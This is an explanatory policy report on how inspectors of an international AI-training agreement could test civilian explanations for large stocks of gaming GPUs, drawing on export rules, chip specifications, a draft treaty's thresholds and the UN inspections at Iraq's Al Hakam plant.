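# Civilian explanations for large stocks of gaming GPUs, and how inspectors could test them

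## What gaming GPUs are and why an AI agreement might have to count them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Gaming GPUs go into personal computers, on a card with its own memory and fans. The most powerful ones are in the GeForce RTX line from Nvidia, a US chipmaker. Gaming GPUs draw the images in video games, and they can also train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies put them in data centers to stream games to players, render films and run scientific simulations, and until recently cryptocurrency miners bought them in bulk.

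To enforce an international agreement that limits AI training, inspectors would need to know who holds the chips capable of it, and this range of uses makes it harder to tell what gaming cards are for. A company with 50,000 of them can give a civilian reason that may well be true. Inspectors then have to work out whether the stated use needs 50,000 cards. How much their answer matters depends on what the cards can do for AI.

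### From game graphics to AI

A game draws each frame by computing the color of every pixel. A 4K display has about 8.3 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the game must compute about 500 million pixel colors a second, most of them independently. A computer's central processor has a few fast cores and would work through the pixels in small batches, while a GPU spreads them over thousands of slower cores. Much of the geometry is also matrix arithmetic. To turn or move an object, the software multiplies the coordinates of its corners by a matrix, which is a small grid of numbers.

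Current AI is based on neural networks, which consist mostly of the same operation at a much larger size. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of parameters, the adjustable values that determine how the model behaves. Since 2018, Nvidia has built special matrix units, called tensor cores, into its gaming cards. Games use them to sharpen low-resolution images, and AI software uses them for its own multiplications.

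Training sets the model's parameters. The software runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, calculates how much each parameter contributed to that error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this across the whole data set. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. For a language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two.

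Running a model and training it differ more sharply in how much memory they need. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on one good gaming card. The usual training method also stores a correction and running averages for every parameter, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. The same model then needs about 112 GB, before counting any intermediate results, and no GeForce card holds that much. Developers therefore split training across several cards, or many thousands for the largest models. The cards have to exchange results at every step, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of the cards.

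### The cards compared

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data center GPU from 2022 that is no longer the company's fastest product. The table compares the server-module version of the H100 with the top gaming cards of Nvidia's last two generations. The figures are Nvidia's specifications, rounded, except for the H100's price. Nvidia publishes no list price for it, so the table gives the range that resellers have typically asked.

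| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 660 | 840 | 1,980 |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers and 32-bit sums (trillion operations per second) | 165 | 210 | 990 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (per second) | 1.0 terabytes | 1.8 terabytes | 3.35 terabytes |
| Links between cards (both directions, per second) | PCI Express slot only, 64 GB | PCI Express slot only, 128 GB | NVLink, 900 GB |
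| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | about $25,000 to $40,000 |

With 8-bit numbers, an RTX 5090 reaches 42% of the H100's peak speed. The share falls to about a fifth in the second row, which describes a common setting for training, because Nvidia runs GeForce cards at half rate in that setting. The largest difference is in how fast the chips exchange data with their neighbors. An H100 does this over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection, at seven times the rate of an RTX 5090, which has only the ordinary slot that connects it to the host machine.

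However, high-end gaming cards offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar of data center GPUs, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. At list prices, a $1,999 RTX 5090 delivers about six times the 8-bit speed per dollar of a $30,000 H100. But few buyers now pay $1,999. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* found the card at only three third-party resellers in October 2026, for no less than $7,199. At that price, the advantage shrinks to less than twofold, and a buyer who wants to train large models has little reason to put up with the slow links.

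### Counting chips or watching what they do

Possession-based verification checks an agreement by establishing who holds which chips and how many. A party without enough chips can't complete a large training run. Use-based verification establishes what the chips are computing. It can allow civilian work to continue, but inspectors need some view into running machines, which usually hold their owners' trade secrets or customers' data.

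Counting works well for data center GPUs. Each can cost as much as a car, so owners keep track of them. Few organizations outside AI and scientific computing have a reason to own thousands. A handful of companies design them, and most of the GPUs reach users through server makers and large cloud firms, so an inspector can request records from a short list of companies.

US export licensing gives an idea of how closely an authority can follow such chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of export controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter who wants case-by-case review of a sale to China, rather than a likely refusal, to report how many units of the product it has shipped in the United States. An independent laboratory tests samples from each shipment. The application also describes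 how the recipient will screen its customers and lists remote users in China and seven other places.

Gaming GPUs, such as Nvidia's GeForce cards, are hard to count because manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year through distributors, retailers and PC builders, and many are later resold. A count is also hard to interpret, since 20,000 gaming cards could be used for game streaming or for training AI models. A draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, would require holders to declare any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, but people disagree about whether such rules should cover gaming cards. If they do, inspectors will have to consider what the holder says the cards are used for, as well as how many there are.

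### The line in US export rules

American export controls already depend on telling gaming cards from data center GPUs. BIS controls AI chips under an entry on its control list numbered 3A090, which got its two main paragraphs from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines the measure it uses, total processing performance (TPP), as follows:

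TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. It counts as two operations, as it does on chipmakers' datasheets, which is why the TPP formula has a factor of 2. An RTX 5090 performs about 419 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 419 × 8, or about 6,700. The same calculation gives about 5,280 for the RTX 4090. The H100's TPP is 15,824.

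The entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose. Below that, it exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers, but it can cover data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, depending on their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters).

Nvidia has designed cards to fit under that limit. After the 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, the company made a slower RTX 4090D for China, and PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) confirmed that its TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 5090D V2, the Chinese version of the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 4,750, based on Nvidia's published speed. Its chip measures roughly 750 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 6.3. The entry controls data center products of that speed starting at a density of 1.6, and the stricter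 of its two main paragraphs applies from 5.92. The same chip would therefore need a license if Nvidia sold it for servers, but it falls outside the entry because Nvidia sells it for gaming.

TPP alone doesn't explain every decision about these cards. Asia Times reports that Washington blocked an earlier Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, even though it had the same nominal AI speed as the V2. The card had reached the market by then, and Cao (2025), in *Nvidia's consumer graphics cards see price hikes in China*, described it as especially popular there. The likely reason for the block is memory bandwidth. A Tom's Hardware article on a workstation card mentions an export limit of 1.4 terabytes per second. The RTX 5090D had the full 1.8 of the RTX 5090, while the V2 has about 1.3. The limit does not appear in entry 3A090, and the Commerce Department may have set it by letter to Nvidia, just as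 it used a letter in April 2025 to stop sales of the H20, a data center GPU cut down for China.

The US controls exports of the plain RTX 5090 to China but does not ban them outright. Press reports contradict each other on this. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* calls the card banned, while Tom's Hardware includes it among cards that comply with US controls. The card is controlled because its TPP of 6,700 is over the limit, as is the RTX 4090's. But according to *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a license exception is available for controlled chips that their makers did not design or market for data centers. The exporter notifies BIS beforehand, and BIS can refuse. An exporter can also apply for an ordinary license. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications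 for China case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6.5 terabytes per second, and the RTX 5090 is well under both thresholds.

The exception suits a sale to one known customer but hardly suits retail, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on the notification allows only one end user and bars distributors from taking part. A Chinese shop can't stock RTX 5090s that way, which is probably why people in the trade call the card banned. An RTX 5090 or 4090 that entered China lawfully under these rules should have a notification or license with the end user's name, which an inspector can ask for. If the holder has neither, the cards may have come through resellers or smugglers, but that doesn't show whether they are used for AI.

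Later amendments seem to have left this line unchanged. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in a note about chip factories. A larger interim rule followed in November. According to The Legal 500's summary, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rule imposes a worldwide license requirement for advanced GPUs bound for data centers that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned customers. It also adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The summary lists no change to the limit of 4,800 or to the treatment of gaming cards.

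### What Chinese companies have bought

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs. Tom's Hardware gives the period as a single year, while a fuller account on the Taiwanese news site UDN, *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, gives it as 2026 up to that point. The purchases were mainly of the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090. The first two are workstation cards, from a separate line that Nvidia sells to engineers and designers at higher prices and often with more memory. Neither account separates gaming cards from workstation cards, so the total can't be treated as a million gaming cards. A million RTX 5090s would amount to about 420,000 H100-equivalents by TPP.

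The buyers turned to these cards because they could not get enough other chips. UDN puts the supply of Chinese AI chips at up to 3.5 million for the year, against demand of well over 5 million. It also reports that the Nvidia cards are weaker than Huawei's Ascend 910C in most respects, and that companies use them for simpler jobs such as prefilling, not for frontier training. Prefilling is the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's prompt. The software can process all the prompt's tokens together, so this stage depends heavily on arithmetic speed, which is high on gaming cards. Generating the answer requires reading the model's parameters from memory again for every new token, so the cards' lower memory bandwidth slows that stage.

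Reports about a newer workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, contain larger numbers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million, mainly for inference, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, and orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million. But the companies expect to receive only some tens of thousands of cards within four months, as The Standard relays in *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*, so an estimate of a country's stock should start from deliveries rather than orders.

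Evidence about gaming cards alone is thinner, but it goes back further. Cao found AI companies rushing to stockpile RTX 5090-series cards in the spring of 2025, after the H20 ban, with RTX 5090D prices up more than 10% in a month. China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI* describes workshops that were already stripping thousands of gaming cards a month and rebuilding them on new boards. A Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times says that many developers used the RTX 5090D V2 for both training and inference, but he gives no numbers, and the rest of the article describes hobbyists and small-scale work at home. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* says that buyers could have racked the card at scale, not that they did.

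China's own customs service put the RTX 5090D V2 on a list of banned goods on May 15, 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The newspaper based its report on a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. The card had gone on sale in China in August 2025, so the period for regular imports lasted about nine months. A holder who claims to have imported a large batch after that would need to explain how. The slower RTX 5080 remained available and, as Asia Times notes, is not covered by US controls.

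Chinese restrictions have not reliably stopped purchases, however. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) reported that China's internet regulator told large technology companies in September 2025 to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. A year later the same card was among the main models in the Financial Times count, so an official ban is weak evidence that a stock does not exist.

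### How far a stockpile could go

IAPS studied what would happen if Chinese buyers tried to collect as many high-end gaming cards as they could. The study's summary page is undated, but the study was most likely written in 2024, because it treats GPT-5 as a future model and the US budget for fiscal year 2025 as a request still before Congress. Its figures are simulated forecasts to 2035 under three scenarios: legal imports that avoid provoking tighter US controls, massive legal investment, and legal imports plus smuggling under better enforcement. IAPS considered the massive-investment scenario implausible and meant it as an upper bound.

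In the simulations, stockpiles reached hundreds of thousands to millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to roughly a third. IAPS estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035, with the gap widening because Nvidia improves its data center GPUs faster. The practical obstacles to training on gaming cards were driver software, the shape of the cards, and license terms that forbid data center use and limit support. IAPS thought a serious engineering effort could manage all of them.

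By its estimate, the stockpile would be too small to keep up with the frontier of AI and would equal about a fifth or less of the computing power from China's own AI chips. It could still quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A rough calculation supports the GPT-4 claim. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the 16-bit speed in the table, 100,000 RTX 5090s running at 30% of their peak would complete that in about 37 days. Thirty percent is optimistic for cards with such slow links, but even at 10% the training would take less than four months.

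Companies bought a million cards in less than a year, a faster pace than the study's ten-year horizon suggested. The comparison is loose, because that million includes workstation cards and belongs to many companies, whereas IAPS modeled a single coordinated effort. IAPS also expected demand for gaming cards to depend on whether China could make enough chips of its own, and so far it can't.

The finding that a stockpile would trail the frontier is more reassuring for export-control officials, who are concerned with a race between countries, than for inspectors of an agreement on training. Such an agreement would hold everyone below some limit, perhaps well below what the best data centers could do, and a hidden cluster would only have to exceed that limit to matter. If the limit were near the scale of GPT-4, 100,000 gaming cards would be enough to exceed it.

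## How to compare a stock of cards with what its declared use needs

An inspector can start with two calculations. The first converts the cards to AI computing capacity, which shows whether the agreement covers them. The second subtracts the number of cards the declared use needs from the number the holder has. Most of the work is finding figures that don't depend on the holder's word.

### Converting cards to AI capacity

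The conversion uses TPP, the measure of peak speed from the US export rules, and divides by the TPP of one H100:

H100-equivalents = number of cards × TPP per card ÷ 15,824

Ten thousand RTX 4090s come to 10,000 × 5,285 ÷ 15,824, or about 3,340 H100-equivalents. If the holder has several card models, the inspector repeats the calculation for each one and adds the results.

A card's TPP is easy to get wrong because chipmakers advertise the largest number they can. Nvidia advertises 1.3 quadrillion AI operations per second for the RTX 4090, but that figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed by skipping zeros in specially prepared models. The card's TPP of 5,285 is calculated from its speed without sparsity, 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

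Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090, which assumes both sparsity and 4-bit numbers. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by 4 for the bit length, gives a TPP of 6,704, or 0.42 H100s. An inspector who mistook it for a dense 8-bit figure and multiplied 3,352 by 8 would rate the card at 1.7 H100s. Nvidia advertises the much cheaper RTX 4060 at 242 trillion 8-bit operations per second, also with sparsity, so its TPP is 968.

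MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets a threshold to test these numbers against. It defines a covered chip cluster as one whose chips together exceed 16 H100-equivalents of either speed (a total TPP above 253,184) or memory (more than 1,280 GB).

| | TPP per card | Memory per card | Cards needed to pass the speed limit | Cards needed to pass the memory limit |
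|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4060 | 968 | 8 GB | 262 | 161 |

A stock of faster cards reaches the speed limit before the memory limit, while cheap cards reach the memory limit first because they have a lot of memory for their speed. For example, two hundred RTX 4060s amount to only about 12 H100-equivalents, but their combined 1,600 GB of memory exceeds the threshold.

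### Would an internet café count?

A large internet café could own 200 computers with such cards. Whether it would have to declare them depends on how the draft defines "AI chip" and "cluster".

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as chips designed primarily for AI, which gaming cards are not, but they also include GPUs in general and hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI. They leave the exact wording to an annex and acknowledge in their notes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their working rule is that the agreement covers any chips above the threshold that someone could set up to train or run AI, so on that reading it covers gaming cards.

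The draft applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". Chips form a networked cluster if they are co-located, if the connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. The definitions don't specify how close together co-located chips have to be. One example is three H100 servers in the same building, so the chips in a café's computers might also count as co-located.

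Even if the parties agreed on a narrower meaning of co-location, the café would probably fail the bandwidth test, which is set at 25 gigabits per second. An ordinary office network gives each computer a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, so 200 computers have a total of 200 gigabits per second. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits because almost no internet connection outside a data center is that fast. That is true of a café's internet connection, but the definition adds up the connections inside the café.

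MIRI did not intend this, because it wanted limits that ordinary people would never break by accident. Scher and colleagues point out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than hobbyists spend. But gaming cards can exceed the limits for much less. At launch prices, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000 and 161 RTX 4060s about $48,000. The café exceeds the memory limit, which MIRI added later to make it harder to spread a training run over many small sites.

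The two MIRI texts also describe the memory differently. The draft refers to "accelerator memory", which would include the memory on any graphics card. MIRI's 2026 article explains the change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, which chipmakers stack next to the processor in data center GPUs. GeForce cards use cheaper GDDR memory. If the limit applied only to high-bandwidth memory, the café would be exempt, and so would any stock of gaming cards below the speed limit.

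If a café were covered, its government would have 120 days to register the café's cards, recording their location, model, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The cards would also have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues expect the owners of small clusters to move their chips to larger data centers and use them remotely, which would be hard for a business whose customers play at its computers. Inspectors would need a ruling on such cases before their visits began.

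### Why rated speed overstates training speed

The threshold counts every card at its rated speed. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because that many would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. They assumed that the chips would use 8-bit numbers and do useful training work at half their peak speed (50% utilization). They called these assumptions "realistic but optimistic".

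They are too optimistic for an RTX 4090. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in 32 bits. In that setting the card runs at half rate, which Nvidia puts at 165 trillion operations per second. The cards do less useful work than that because they also spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Ten thousand RTX 4090s have a combined peak of 1.65 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in this setting. The time they need for 10²⁴ operations is:

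At 30% utilization: 10²⁴ ÷ (0.30 × 1.65 × 10¹⁸) = 2.0 million seconds, or about 23 days

At 10% utilization: 10²⁴ ÷ (0.10 × 1.65 × 10¹⁸) = 6.1 million seconds, or about 70 days

An inspector who treated the same stock as 3,340 H100s and used the draft's assumptions would calculate that it could perform 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days. A stock of 48 RTX 4090s is just over the threshold, but it would need about 13 years to perform that many operations, even at 30% utilization.

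Both percentages are assumptions, and even 10% may be too high because the cards have little memory and slow connections between them. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations. At 16 bytes per parameter, each copy of the model needs 128 GB of memory, which takes at least six RTX 4090s, so 10,000 cards can hold about 1,660 copies. After every training step, the copies have to combine their corrections to the parameters, which are about 16 GB per copy.

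If each step covers 4 million tokens, a common size, the six cards running each copy of the model can process their share in about a tenth of a second at full speed. Sending 16 GB over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection takes about 13 seconds, so the cards would be idle 99% of the time and the training run would take years. A network ten times as fast would raise utilization to roughly 8%. Engineers can reduce how much data the cards exchange, so utilization could be higher than these figures, but the example still shows how much a stock's training speed depends on its network.

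The estimate can also be wrong in the other direction. Nvidia's document lists the full 660 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers, even with 32-bit sums. Training at 8 bits is harder to keep stable, but a developer who managed it could cut the computing time to as little as a quarter. The time spent waiting for the network would fall by much less.

A slow cluster could also exceed the draft's limit on further training of existing models, which is 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. Ten thousand RTX 4090s would reach it in a week at 10% utilization and in 70 days at 1%. An inspector should therefore worry at least as much about a stock being used to modify a published model as about it being used to train a new one.

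### Finding the unexplained surplus

Once inspectors know what the cards could do, they can ask how many of them the declared use accounts for:

Unexplained surplus = cards held − cards needed at peak, including spares

The number of cards needed at peak is the largest load at any one time divided by the load one card can handle, plus a reasonable reserve. Suppose a company says it uses 10,000 RTX 4090s to stream games. According to its records, at most 6,000 people play at once, and each player takes up one card. With a 10% reserve, the company needs 6,600 cards, so 3,400 are surplus. Those surplus cards amount to about 1,140 H100-equivalents and, at 10% utilization, would perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly seven months.

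The calculation uses peak demand because a streaming service must have enough cards for its busiest evening. This is fair to the holder, but a surplus of zero doesn't rule out AI work, since cards needed in the evening may be free overnight.

The company also needs a reason for the size of its reserve. If 5% of the cards fail each year and replacements take three months to arrive, a reserve of a little over 1% covers the failures during the wait. A 30% reserve needs another explanation. The company may expect to grow, in which case it should have budgets, signed contracts or building plans from before the inspection.

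Small errors matter because the surplus is the difference between two large numbers. If the count of cards in the streaming example could be off by 2% and the estimate of need by 20%, the surplus lies somewhere between 1,880 and 4,920 cards. The company would have to explain even the lower figure. But if the estimated need were 9,000 cards instead of 6,600, the same errors would allow anything from a shortage of 1,000 cards to a surplus of 3,000, and the inspector could not tell whether the company had more cards than it needed.

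Forty-eight RTX 4090s are enough to pass the draft's threshold, but they are only half a percent of a stock of 10,000, and no estimate of demand is that precise. Inspectors can use this method to find a large surplus in a large stock, but not to show that the holder has fewer than 48 cards to spare. A surplus also doesn't prove a violation, since companies sometimes buy too many cards by mistake or keep old ones that they can't sell at a good price.

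### Records for each side

Both sides of the subtraction depend on records, and each kind has its own weakness.

| Record | What it helps to establish | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and sales | Cards held | It may leave out used cards and purchases by related companies, or include orders that never arrived |
| Customs entries | Cards held | Smuggled cards don't appear, and cards inside finished computers may count only as computers |
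| Serial numbers | Cards held | Labels may be missing or duplicated, and a rebuilt card may carry a new number |
| Electricity bills | Cards running | They include cooling and other equipment, and don't show what the cards compute |
| Customer accounts and payments | Cards needed | Accounts may be inactive or belong to related companies |
| Output, such as hours streamed or frames rendered | Cards needed | The holder may overstate it or may have produced it on other machines |

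The seller's records are better evidence of how many cards a buyer holds than the buyer's own records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies and comparing them with what owners declare. They expect even secret government projects to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This works less well for gaming cards because, under the draft, governments would make a reasonable effort to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, and a sale of one or two RTX 4090s or 5090s falls below that.

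Customs data can miss many chips, even expensive ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and such a wide range suggests that the true number is very uncertain. Inspectors can use serial numbers to catch double counting and to trace cards to their original sale. However, some Chinese workshops move the chips from gaming cards to new boards, and a serial number on the old board may then be no help in tracing the chip.

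A site's electricity bill can limit how many cards it could have been using. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so 10,000 of them at full power need 4.5 megawatts, not counting their host machines and cooling. If a site uses 1.5 megawatts on average, it can't have kept more than about 3,300 cards running at full power. A company that claims all 10,000 were rendering around the clock has overstated its need. The bill doesn't show how many idle cards are on the shelves.

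An inspector can estimate how many cards the company needs more reliably from payments by unrelated customers than from a list of accounts, because banks and tax authorities also have records of the payments. The inspector should also check that all the records cover the same period, because a company can explain away almost any surplus by comparing this year's stock with the demand it expects in three years.

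### The growth medium at Al Hakam

United Nations inspectors in Iraq used the same kind of subtraction in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a Special Commission to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared one site, Al Hakam, as a factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. According to the United Nations (2003), Iraq listed the site in 1991 and 1992 as having no role in biological warfare, and the commission inspected it.

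Visits alone did not settle what Al Hakam was for. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, an internal report from a 1994 inspection described the plant as unsuitable for producing biological weapons, which infuriated some of the team's own members. That autumn, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the commission tried to account for the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired, and the result strengthened its suspicion of the plant.

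Growth medium is the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but a weapons program needs tons. Iraq said that a state import agency had bought its medium for hospitals, and did not claim that it was for Al Hakam. In the United Nations' April *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), the commission reported that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, by Iraq's own account, but that the agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone.

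The purchase of about 39 tons of medium would have supplied hospitals for 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. Hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kg in that time, so even a generous reserve could not explain the purchase. Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, and the other 17 tons were missing.

Iraq called the order a one-time mistake, and the commission tested that claim against other details. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, but hospitals normally buy packages of 1 kg or less because an opened package spoils quickly. The order left out the types that hospitals use most. The health ministry also kept buying small packages through its own import office. These included two types of which the agency had bought more than two tons only months earlier. The commission also found evidence of more large purchases in 1989 and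 1990.

Iraq's explanation for the missing 17 tons was no better. It said it had sent them to hospitals in regions where rioters later destroyed both the medium and the records. But it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and it never resupplied the hospitals that had supposedly lost theirs. Iraq presented documents as evidence of the deliveries, then admitted it had "recreated" those documents.

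The commission also compared Al Hakam with its declared use. The building for animals had costly air filters that a laboratory working with infectious agents would need but a feed factory would not. Iraq had built the plant in great secrecy and had falsely declared the destination of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, that it bought for the site. In April 1995 the United Nations report concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and had used part of them. Despite this strong suspicion, the commission still could not say what Iraq had made.

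Iraq itself supplied much of the missing proof. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) describes how Iraq admitted on July 1 that it had produced biological agents for an offensive program, but denied putting them into weapons. In August, General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run the weapons programs for long periods, left for Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and the commission obtained a large cache of documents. A later UN report, quoted by the research group FAS, stated that Iraq had built Al Hakam as a dedicated biological warfare plant. The commission decided to destroy the plant.

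Subtracting what hospitals used from what Iraq imported had given inspectors good reason for suspicion, but they needed an admission, a defector and documents to settle the case. Iraq's surplus was also unusually large. The country had imported nearly two hundred times what its hospitals used in a year, whereas a company with gaming cards may have only 50% more than it needs. Inspectors of such a company will have to rely even more on other details, as they did on packaging and order history in Iraq. For graphics cards, these might be the choice of model, the network equipment bought with them and the dates of the orders.

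Even after 1995, the commission could not complete its accounts for biological weapons. *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) passed on the commission's assessment that there was "no firm basis for either side" of a balance. The commission also acknowledged that many of its early positive findings had been wrong because it had taken Iraq's declarations at face value. It asked for records of what Iraq had acquired, produced and destroyed.

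A former member of the program later told the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that about 550 kg of the medium Iraq had declared lost went into anthrax production. Missing graphics cards may also have been diverted, so inspectors should keep them in the count. The MIRI draft counts broken and discarded chips as working until inspectors certify that the owner has destroyed them.

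Several people also told the Iraq Survey Group that Al Hakam's work on a bacterial pesticide between 1991 and 1996 was a cover for keeping the equipment. Similarly, a company can have real streaming customers and still own far more cards than it needs to serve them, so its streaming output accounts only for the cards that produced it.

In August 1998, Iraq demanded that the commission either prove the country still had banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. Türk and van Walsum relayed that the commission refused because Iraq controlled the most important information and the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosing it. An AI agreement would similarly need to make holders responsible for explaining surplus cards. If inspectors had to prove what the extra cards were for, a holder could simply decline to explain them.

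## Cloud gaming and internet cafés

Cloud gaming is one of the more believable civilian explanations for a data center full of gaming cards. A streaming company runs games on its own machines and sends the picture over the internet, so its customers can play demanding games on a phone or an old laptop. Internet cafés could similarly explain cards at thousands of smaller sites. Because both businesses exist on a large scale, an inspector will usually learn more by asking how many players the company has and whether it needs these particular cards to serve them than by asking whether the story is true.

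### From button press to picture

*PilotFish* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how a cloud game works. When the player presses a button, an app sends the input to a host machine in a data center. The game runs on that machine's processor, which updates the scene and sends drawing commands to the graphics card. The card draws the frame, and a separate circuit on the card compresses it into video. The host machine sends the video to the player's device, which decodes and shows it. At 60 frames a second, a new frame is due every 16.7 milliseconds.

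Cloud gaming companies gave each player a dedicated server, according to Zhang and colleagues, because a game needs new frames for as long as someone is playing and keeps its scenery in the card's memory throughout. By contrast, one machine can serve a website to thousands of visitors because they spend most of their time reading. When Zhang and colleagues ran two games on one card, the frame rate of *Red Dead Redemption 2* dropped from 60 to 20 frames per second because the games' busy moments coincided, although the card still had idle time.

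The cards also have to be near the players. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 1,500 kilometers away takes at least 15 milliseconds, nearly as long as a frame lasts, and routers add more delay. Nvidia advertises network delays under 30 milliseconds for its GeForce Now service in *GeForce NOW Brings RTX 5080 Power to the Ultimate Membership*. GamesMarket reported that Nvidia's 2025 upgrade of the service started with Frankfurt, Paris and four US cities, and Jon Peddie Research reported that Nvidia planned to upgrade about three data centers a week. An idle card in Chicago is little help to a player in Paris, so a company needs enough cards in each region for that region's busiest evening.

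### Services that don't run on GeForce cards

GeForce Now's most expensive tier doesn't seem to use ordinary GeForce cards. Nvidia describes the hardware as "GeForce RTX 5080-class", with 62 trillion operations per second and 48 GB of memory. The RTX 5080 sold in shops is slightly slower and has only 16 GB. Nvidia's figures are close to half those of an RTX Pro 6000, a professional card with 96 GB, so two players probably share one. Particle.news' *Nvidia Upgrades GeForce Now Ultimate to RTX 5080–Level Performance With Price Unchanged*, a short news summary, also describes the hardware as data center GPUs.

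Microsoft built its service on the chips from its Xbox consoles. Zhang and colleagues mention two of these chips, with speeds of about 6 and 12 trillion operations per second. That was in 2022, so an inspector should check what Microsoft uses now. On this evidence, neither service gives anyone a reason to own thousands of GeForce cards.

GeForce Now is still a useful yardstick for the size of the cloud gaming business. *GeForce NOW Turns Six* (Palumbo, 2026) reported that its users had streamed more than a billion hours in the six years to February 2026, an average of about 19,000 people playing at any moment. The current figure is surely higher, and an evening peak higher again. But even at ten times the average, one of the world's best-known services would have fewer than 200,000 players at once. A little-known company would need good evidence to support a claim of 50,000 simultaneous players.

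### Haima Cloud

Haima Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out graphics computing, describes its machines in *業務*, the business section of the draft prospectus it filed to list its shares in Hong Kong. At the end of October 2025, it had more than 10,000 GPU servers, containing tens of thousands of GPUs, at 68 locations. It served over 26 million users a month, and 97.5% of them could connect to a site in their own province or region.

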